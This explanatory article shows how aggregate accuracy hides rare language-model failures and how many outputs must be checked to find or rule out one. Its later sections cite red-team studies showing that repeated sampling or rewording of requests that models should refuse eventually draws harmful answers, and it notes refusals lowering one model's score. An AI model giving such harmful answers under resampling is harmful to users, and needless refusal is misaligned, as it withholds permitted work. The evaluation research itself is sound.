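# Why aggregate accuracy misses rare failures in language models, and when automated behavioural tests can replace manual review of outputs

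## What do an accuracy score, a manual review and a behavioural test each measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train it by running it on a large body of text, the training data, and adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits that text well. They don't write its behaviour line by line, so they have to run the model to find out how it will respond to a given message. Evaluation means doing this systematically, and before a release it usually involves computing an accuracy score, reading outputs, or running tests for particular faults.

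Suppose an online shop is deciding whether to let a model answer its customers' messages. The model can look up an order, cancel it, issue a refund or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Most messages are routine, such as a question about where a parcel is. A few are harder to handle, such as a request to cancel "the blue one" from a customer with two open orders.

### Accuracy on held-out data

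To compute an accuracy score, the shop needs messages that the model did not train on, because a model can do well on its training data just by memorising it. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on "one simple trick", which is to split the data into a training set and a test set. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, but they use the test set, also known as held-out data, only for scoring.

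The shop takes 1,000 old messages, and an experienced member of staff writes down what the assistant should do with each. The assistant gets 940 right. Accuracy is the number of correct items divided by the total number, so here it is 940 / 1,000, or 94%. A single accuracy figure for the entire test set is called aggregate accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the same quantity in terms of errors. Take a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ. The empirical error is

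R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output falls from the right answer. If ℓ is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one, the empirical error is 1 minus the accuracy, or 6% for the shop. But the shop does not care about 1,000 old messages for their own sake. It wants the expected error, the average over all the messages that the same source might produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of it: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions sometimes suffice.

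These conditions are easy to break. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators often cannot know whether the test was in a model's training data. One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that scores models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But a secret test can still break the requirement of one fixed distribution. The mix of inputs that a system receives in use is its *deployment distribution*. If the shop collected its 1,000 messages in spring, they contain few complaints about late Christmas presents. The 94% score is then a good estimate of accuracy on spring messages, rather than on the deployment distribution.

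An accuracy score can refer to two different quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider population.

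### Why one number became the standard

Benchmarks, meaning shared tests with a common scoring rule, began as a way to choose which computer to buy. Buyers ran the same program on several machines, a practice that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes as fairly common by 1976. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) relay the recollection of John Mashey, a founder of the hardware benchmarking group SPEC, that vendors in the late 1980s published some numbers for some applications, and that there were so many numbers that buyers were confused. SPEC had vendors run a common set of programs and report a single figure, the geometric mean of their speed-ups over a baseline machine. The separate results were still available.

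Artificial intelligence researchers began judging systems by a single score because of a funding crisis. According to Church and Hestness, researchers in the earlier boom would declare the problems in their last proposal solved and then promise something more ambitious in the next, and a bust followed. Charles Wayne restarted American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and Church and Hestness doubt that any other kind of programme could have been funded at the time. The US defence research agency DARPA later adopted what researchers call the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same public training data and the organisers score the results on unseen data.

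The arrangement was cheap and quick to run. Researchers no longer had to wait for an infrequent evaluation to learn whether a change had helped, an advantage that *More than Marketing?* (2024) singles out in its history of benchmarks. Testing a system on real users is expensive and slow, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Because each system has a single score, anyone can also sort the systems into a public ranking, called a leaderboard.

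*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that leaderboards produced more accurate language systems but sacrificed fairness, efficiency and robustness, which users also value. Church and Hestness add that leaderboards rarely include error bars. They also report Jack Godfrey's observation of a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and how they did on the tasks that sponsors cared about. A company that picks a model for its high leaderboard rank faces the same gap.

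### Reading outputs, and testing for a named fault

It matters a great deal which 60 messages the shop's assistant got wrong, and describing them takes a few more terms. A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as all messages from customers with two open orders. A *property* is a stated requirement that an output can meet or violate, such as never telling a customer an order is cancelled before the cancellation has gone through.

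A *long-tail failure* is a failure that is rare overall. It may occur only on uncommon inputs, or in a small fraction of runs, since a model can respond differently to the same message on different occasions. In NIST's analysis, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the tables than on the arguments, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Although the averages are the same, a shop looking for failures on uncommon inputs should try more kinds of message, while a shop looking for failures that occur in a small fraction of runs should send the same message many times.

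Manual review means that people read a model's outputs and judge them, with or without a fixed list of faults. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their teaching, recommend starting without a detailed list and writing free notes on whatever looks wrong, because reviewers who follow a checklist can overlook problems outside it. In their example, which is close to the shop's, a support assistant hands refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. Someone realises how frustrating this is for the customer only after reading several of the conversations. An accuracy score could not have revealed the problem, because every reply was correct according to the answer key.

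Once someone has noticed and described a fault, the shop can test for it. A *behavioural test* checks a property using only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method brought the idea from software engineering to language systems. For an assistant that cancels orders, Husain and Shankar suggest checking whether it selected the correct order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it. They note that a high score on a general science or programming benchmark is little help here, since those benchmarks don't use the shop's systems.

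A *grader* is the rule, program or model that decides whether an output passes. It has to check the right evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an assistant that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. The shop could invent a customer with two orders, send the awkward message about the blue one, and then have a short program inspect the order records. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests, with results for each property. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund test, one grader checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less, and another, a language model, assesses whether the assistant showed empathy.

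| | Accuracy score | Manual review | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Held-out inputs with right answers | Outputs, and people able to judge them | Inputs that bear on one property, and a grader |
| Reports | An average | Notes and examples, sometimes counts | A pass rate for that property |
| Costs | Labelling at the start, then little per run | Skilled reading time at every review | Building and upkeep; runs are cheap with a code grader, dearer with a model |
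| Question it answers | How often is the model right on inputs like these? | What is going wrong? | Does this fault occur on these inputs, and how often? |

The three methods overlap somewhat. A reviewer who reads 500 random conversations and counts the bad ones is estimating an average, as an accuracy score does, and accuracy can also be computed for a single slice of the data. The methods differ mainly in how much someone must decide beforehand. An accuracy score requires the right answers in advance, and a behavioural test requires a description of the fault. A reviewer without a checklist needs neither, so manual review can reveal a fault nobody had named. The same freedom makes manual review slow and uneven, and Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue and inconsistent coverage among the method's weaknesses.

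The work needed to build a test depends mostly on how it is graded. If a simple rule can detect the fault, Husain and Shankar think a few passing and failing examples may be enough. If detecting it takes judgement, they recommend 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each kind of failure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score. The shop, for example, might end up with forty tests of its order database and none that check whether customers understand its replies.

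### Better, or good enough?

People often confuse the question of which of two models is better with the question of whether a model is good enough to release to customers. Evidence that answers the first question may not answer the second.

Accuracy scores have been good at ranking models, at least in image recognition. Hardt reports that rankings of image classifiers carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree. Researchers built a dataset named ImageNot, which matches the standard ImageNet dataset in size but is otherwise designed to differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking came out the same. The accuracy figures themselves do not carry over, even between similar datasets, because a test with many easy items can raise every model's score without changing their ranking.

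Language model benchmarks commonly pool many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can reorder the leading ones. So the shop should be a little careful even about the claim that model A, at 94%, is better than model B, at 91%.

Even if A really is better, both models might still tell one customer in 300 that an order is cancelled when it is on its way. To decide whether A is good enough, the shop needs a limit for each serious fault and an estimate of how often that fault will occur in deployment. An average over all faults provides neither. As a practical compromise for teams that want few numbers, Husain and Shankar suggest grouping the checks by seriousness and counting an example as passing a group only if it passes every check in it. One group then covers the faults that should block a release, and another covers the faults the team can tolerate.

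How to interpret a test's result also depends on its purpose. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which target tasks the system struggles with and so should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that the system still handles what it used to handle and should pass nearly every time. A pass rate of 70% is reasonable for a capability test, but in a regression test it means that something has broken.

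### What "replacing" manual review could mean

Suppose the shop has a large test suite and wants to stop reading conversations before each release. A person reading those conversations discovers faults, measures known ones and makes the final judgement. Whether it is sensible to stop depends on which of these tasks the tests would take over. Tests might be able to replace manual review for measuring known faults but not for discovering new ones.

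Discovery means finding out that a kind of fault exists, and practitioners disagree about how much tests written in advance can contribute to it. Anthropic recommends writing tests before the system can pass them, partly because this forces a team to specify what success means. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways to anticipate, so teams should write tests only for errors they have already found. They make an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. I suspect the two positions are closer than they sound.

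The tests Anthropic describes specify the behaviour a team wants, but they may not reveal failures the team didn't anticipate. Anthropic also tells teams to keep reading transcripts. A fixed set of tests is therefore not enough to replace manual review for finding unexpected failures.

The case for tests is clearest in measurement, which means estimating how often a known fault occurs. Once the shop has defined a premature cancellation notice and has a grader it can trust, a program can check ten thousand conversations far faster than any reader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It considers automated evaluation often best used as a complement to manual methods, for screening alongside periodic human review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated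 Benchmark Evaluations* says that such evaluations cannot meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

Judgement is deciding what the measured rates mean for the release. If the tests find a premature cancellation notice in one conversation out of 2,000, a program can block the release if that rate exceeds a set limit. Somebody still has to choose the limit and decide what to do about the fault a customer reported last week, for which the shop has no limit yet.

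## Why can a high average hide serious failures?

Aggregate accuracy is a weighted average in which each slice counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the shop sorts its n test messages into slices, with every message in exactly one slice. Slice k contains nₖ messages and the assistant gets cₖ of them right, so its accuracy on that slice is aₖ = cₖ/nₖ. The overall accuracy is then

A = (Σ cₖ)/n = Σ (nₖ/n) aₖ = Σ wₖaₖ

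where wₖ = nₖ/n is the slice's share of the test set. A slice with 1% of the messages can move the average by one percentage point at most, however badly the assistant does on it.

Here is an invented case, in which the shop compares its current assistant with an updated one:

| Slice | Share of messages | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a parcel | 90% | 98% | 98.5% |
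| Changes to a single order | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Cancellations with two open orders | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| All messages | 100% | 96.5% | 96.75% |

The old version's overall score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.965. The new version's is 0.90 × 0.985 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9675. The half-point improvement on parcel questions adds 0.45 points to the overall score, while the drop from 20% to 0 on two-order cancellations subtracts only 0.20. A team that watches the overall score would see an improvement and release the new version.

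When Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers with CheckList, some failed most of the time on certain negated sentences.

The comparison also depends on the mix of messages. Suppose more customers have two open orders before Christmas, and their cancellations replace some of the parcel questions. Once those cancellations exceed about 2.2% of messages, the old version has the higher average again, even though neither version has changed.

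### Errors that do unequal harm

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Out of 10,000 messages, the old version gets 350 wrong and the new one 325. The new version makes 45 fewer mistakes about parcels but 20 more about cancellations. If a cancellation mistake does h times the harm of a parcel mistake, the new version does more harm overall when 20h is greater than 45, or when h is above 2.25. Most shops would probably put h well above that, since a customer whose wrong order is cancelled is much angrier than one who has to ask twice about a delivery.

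The shop could fix this by weighting its errors, but only if it knows which messages are costly to get wrong. In medicine, where the problem is worse, researchers found that they often did not know which cases were the serious ones.

### Groups that nobody labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named the problem. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect how a model performs. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the test set records only the broad label, no one can compute the accuracy for each kind.

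Their most striking case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result. A radiologist then reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. When cases with and without drains were labelled separately, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

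A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated, so the patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the score mostly reflected the easy, less urgent cases.

Hip fractures showed the same problem on a smaller scale. A model with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. A hidden group can also be large. In a set of limb X-rays, degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal images, and the AUC for that group was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the lower score to subtle visual signs and poor labels, and they doubt it would matter much to patients. A gap between groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether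 it is serious.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups: listing and labelling them beforehand, having an expert look through the errors, and having an algorithm cluster similar images. A list includes only the subgroups its author thinks of, and an expert can miss a rare pattern. Clustering worked for the chest drains, which were present in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It barely separated the subgroups of limb X-rays. Seven years later, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. The failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

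### Test data with the same flaw as the training data

The held-out test did not expose the model's trouble with untreated patients because a misleading pattern ran through the whole collection, and a random split put it in both the training and test data. Holding data out protects against memorisation, but not against this kind of pattern.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. On test images from the same source, the ink is good evidence of cancer, so a model that uses it will score higher than one that ignores it. But when a clinic uses the model to help make the diagnosis, nobody has drawn the ink yet. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favour the worse model, and a larger test set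 from the same source would only make that choice look more certain.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Better data would fix the ink problem, but D'Amour and colleagues mainly argue that a failure can remain even when the data have no such flaw. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Training produces one of these models, and the held-out score gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

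If flaws in the data were entirely to blame for these failures, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The models had equivalent held-out scores, but their results varied on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular requirement. This happened in every application the researchers examined, including image recognition, language processing and predictions from health records.

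In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the Camelyon17 dataset to train many models to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals, then tested them on images from another. Models that all scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. Much of this spread remained when they averaged each model design's results over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause.

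The shop faces a similar problem whenever its supplier replaces the model, because the new model may fail on different messages even if it also scores 96.5%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Besides failing on particular kinds of input, a model can fail in only some runs of the same input. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

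Pass@k suits a programmer who can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works. The shop's customers each get one reply, and the shop wants every reply to be right, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout, but not the skill required. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or other tools.

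If c of the n attempts at a prompt are correct, they estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The strictest measure requires four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, so sixteen in all. With cⱼ correct attempts out of six at prompt j, it is

family pass^4 = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), multiplied over j = 1 to 4

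If a model gets three of a family's four prompts right on all six attempts and the fourth right on five of six, its plain accuracy is 23/24, or about 96%. The three perfect prompts each contribute a factor of 1 to family pass^4, and the fourth contributes C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the single failure lowers the score from 1 to one third.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, and in every family they could succeed at least once. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Further down the ranking the two measures pull much further apart:

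| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | At least one of 16 (family pass@4) | All 16 (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The 85.8% reflects a demanding standard of sixteen successes in a row, so it doesn't mean that the best models get one easy question in seven wrong. A model that was right 99% of the time on every prompt, independently, would meet that standard only about 85% of the time, because 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85. For the shop, the figure shows how fast small error rates add up when a system has to work every time.

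On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family of four, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong attempts out of 108, while the other three prompts together produced 11 wrong attempts. A tester who tried only those three would have thought the models were nearly perfect.

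These numbers don't apply directly to everyday use because the test over-represents questions that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a calibration panel had failed it in four attempts. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which makes the selection somewhat less biased against them, but the prompts are still not a random sample of what people ask.

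Errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models reached 83% to 97% family pass^4 on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. More reasoning improved vision only slightly. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A shop whose assistant only reads text can expect fewer failures than the headline figures suggest.

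The human comparison is weaker than the word "easy" implies. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly without calculators or other aids. They weren't asked to answer the variants or to answer any prompt more than once, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores. The human score might be lower than one would guess.

### Answers that never arrived

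An accuracy score usually treats a missing answer as a wrong one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, wrong answers made up 95% of failed attempts, and most of the rest were refusals or responses that reached their length limit. These less common failures can still matter for a particular model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

Yang and Hou (2026) looked more closely at missing answers in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. They collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions. They told the models to reason first and give the final answer last, so a response that hit the length limit could stop before giving one. With a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), this happened in 49 of the 450 Qwen mathematics outputs and 5 of the 300 from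 DeepSeek. It never happened on the science questions.

When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's token limit to 8,192, it produced all five of its missing answers, three of which were correct. Raising the limit is much easier than improving a model's mathematics, but a team that sees only the accuracy score cannot tell which of the two its model needs. Yang and Hou did not rerun the Qwen mathematics problems with the longer limit, so it is unclear how many of those 49 answers would have been correct.

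Yang and Hou also found that the choice of which answers to recheck could reverse a comparison. A rule-based grader put DeepSeek 7.89 points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. They then had three language models re-examine answers that the rules might have wrongly rejected. When they accepted every correction that all three agreed on, DeepSeek led by 6.89 points. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek is better, because the panel reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 apparent failures at that limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77. If it had reviewed Qwen's failures as thoroughly, the gap might have shrunk or disappeared. Two tasks and five models are also too few to establish how common such reversals are.

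### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful, partly because they are stable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.6 points on single attempts and 7.6 points on the stricter measure, family pass^4. Ranking all 18 models by single-attempt accuracy also gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Someone who wanted only to choose the most consistent model on this test could have used the average score.

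Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. That sample is small, but *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models and twelve tests, where the average correlation between tests was 0.73. It also cites studies that needed three or eight factors to describe what models can do. A good overall score is evidence of general ability, but with a correlation of 0.73, a model can still be strong on one test and weak on another.

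The best evidence for relying on averages comes from Miller and colleagues. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. Accuracy often fell on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When accuracies were plotted on a suitably stretched scale, the models lay close to a straight line, except on tumour images. For 219 models tested on a new version of the ImageNet photographs, R² was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect line. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region of the world where it did worst. So an ordinary average sometimes predicts performance on the worst subset of the data too.

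*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in language models. In its evaluation of over 350 models on 16 datasets, accuracy on familiar data was in many cases enough to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when data is noisy and contains irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on new data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, question whether unfamiliar question-answering datasets capture the failures a system might have in real use.

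The straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data may be a product of averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched unfamiliar data for subsets on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. They also found a reversed relationship in about half of a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not.

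A long enough search could turn up a subset with a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and checked it on other models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest examples showed almost no correlation, so neither chance nor difficulty explains the result. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense, since models that improved overall got worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* draws the stronger conclusion that the lines appear because the popular test sets leave out the changes that would make misleading patterns harmful.

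The share of the data that shows the reversal varies widely. Salaudeen and colleagues could find it in only 6% of the examples in a set of object sketches. The overall score does not show whether a system is more like the sketches or the X-rays. To find out how its system handles two-order cancellations, the shop would have to score them separately, but its 1,000 test messages contain only about ten.

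## How many outputs must be checked to find or rule out a rare failure?

Ten two-order cancellations are enough to reveal a fault that occurs half the time, but they can easily miss one that occurs one time in twenty. Suppose the assistant fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others. It then handles one message correctly with probability 1 − p, and n messages in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

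1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten messages this is 99.9% for p = 0.5 and 40% for p = 0.05.

The same formula applies to a failure that could turn up anywhere in the shop's messages. If the assistant announces a cancellation too early in 1 conversation out of 1,000, someone who reads 50 conversations has about a 5% chance of coming across it, and someone who reads 300 has a 26% chance. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, so

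n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3,000 for this fault.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 50 outputs | In 300 | In 3,000 | Outputs for a 95% chance | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | nearly 100% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.3% | about 3 million | 1 |

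At a minute per conversation, one person would take 50 hours to read 3,000 conversations, and 500 hours to read the 30,000 needed for a 1-in-10,000 fault. A shop with a few hundred customers a day might decide that such a fault is too rare to look for. In a system used a million times a day, it would cause 100 failures daily.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more outputs than finding it once. The precision depends mostly on the number of failures found, and it takes roughly 100 failures to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way. For the 1-in-1,000 failure, that means checking about 100,000 outputs.

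### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the shop checks n conversations and finds no premature cancellation notice. The true rate may still be above zero, and the same equation shows how far above. At the rate where a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% after 300 conversations without a failure, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the 3,000 conversations fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

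The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of being safe.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial recorded zero events, and tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Likewise, the shop's bound covers only the failures its grader can detect.

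Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result, one with no failures, should change anyone's mind by comparing two hypotheses, that the system fails at some rate p and that it fails half as often. Red-team evaluations are tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and AdvBench, a public set of prompts for them, has 520. If p is 1%, a clean run of 520 shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. Even a run with one failure would favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate predicts about five. But if p is 1 in 1,000, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

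It is hard to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate because the two hypotheses are so close. But even when 1 in 1,000 is compared with a rate of zero, the odds shift by a factor of only 1.7. A test of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common faults but be nearly worthless for rare ones. Kaur also calculates that for rates below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not shift the odds by a factor of two.

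### Why near-duplicates count for less

These calculations assume independent outputs, but test suites often break that assumption. A test writer can easily fill in a template such as "Please cancel my order for the [item]" in hundreds of ways. If the assistant handles the message correctly for a kettle, it will probably do so for a toaster too, so the second test adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If a test contains n items in families of m, the number of independent items it is worth is roughly

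n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results are within a family. When ρ is 0, every item counts in full. When ρ is 1, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, a whole family acts as a single observation.

Suppose the shop's 3,000 clean messages came from 120 templates with 25 versions each. With ρ = 0.1, they count as about 880 independent messages, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000. With ρ = 0.74, they count as about 160, and the bound is only 1 in 53. These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, but they are clearly much weaker than the bound for 3,000 independent messages.

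The figure of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and recorded how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten versions of each of ten templates. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval does not account for shared templates, and on the ten-template tests its intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

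*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions derived from each of a set of rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule is even higher here, with ρ averaging 0.896 across 30 models. Each rule's questions therefore count as little more than one independent question, and the whole benchmark counts as only about 130.

Shared origin matters less in some tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and for a typical system the project explains only about 3% of the variation in results. Qiu found that 40 tasks from just two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A team therefore has to estimate ρ for its own test, and a pilot can be enough. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used templates based on 15 other questions to predict that the ten-template tests would have 3.49 times the spread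 of the 100-template ones. The measured ratio was 3.52.

Correcting the calculation afterwards is harder with only a few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of computing intervals on simulated tests with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

Repeats of a single message are the extreme case. If the shop sends one message 3,000 times and sees no failure, it has a good bound on the failure rate for that message, but the model may behave differently if the message is even slightly reworded. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 requests that a model should refuse and had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick the first model. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several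 orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting the worst input

A single output shows only whether the model failed that time. If the shop samples the same message many times, it can tell a message that never causes a failure from one that causes a failure in 1 run out of 500. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 requests that a model should refuse. With one output per request, each model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 outputs per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

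Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the chance that one output for a given input shows the failure that input's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect m inputs from the deployment distribution and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. If the failure is one exact piece of text, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. Otherwise, sample many outputs and count the failures.
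2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
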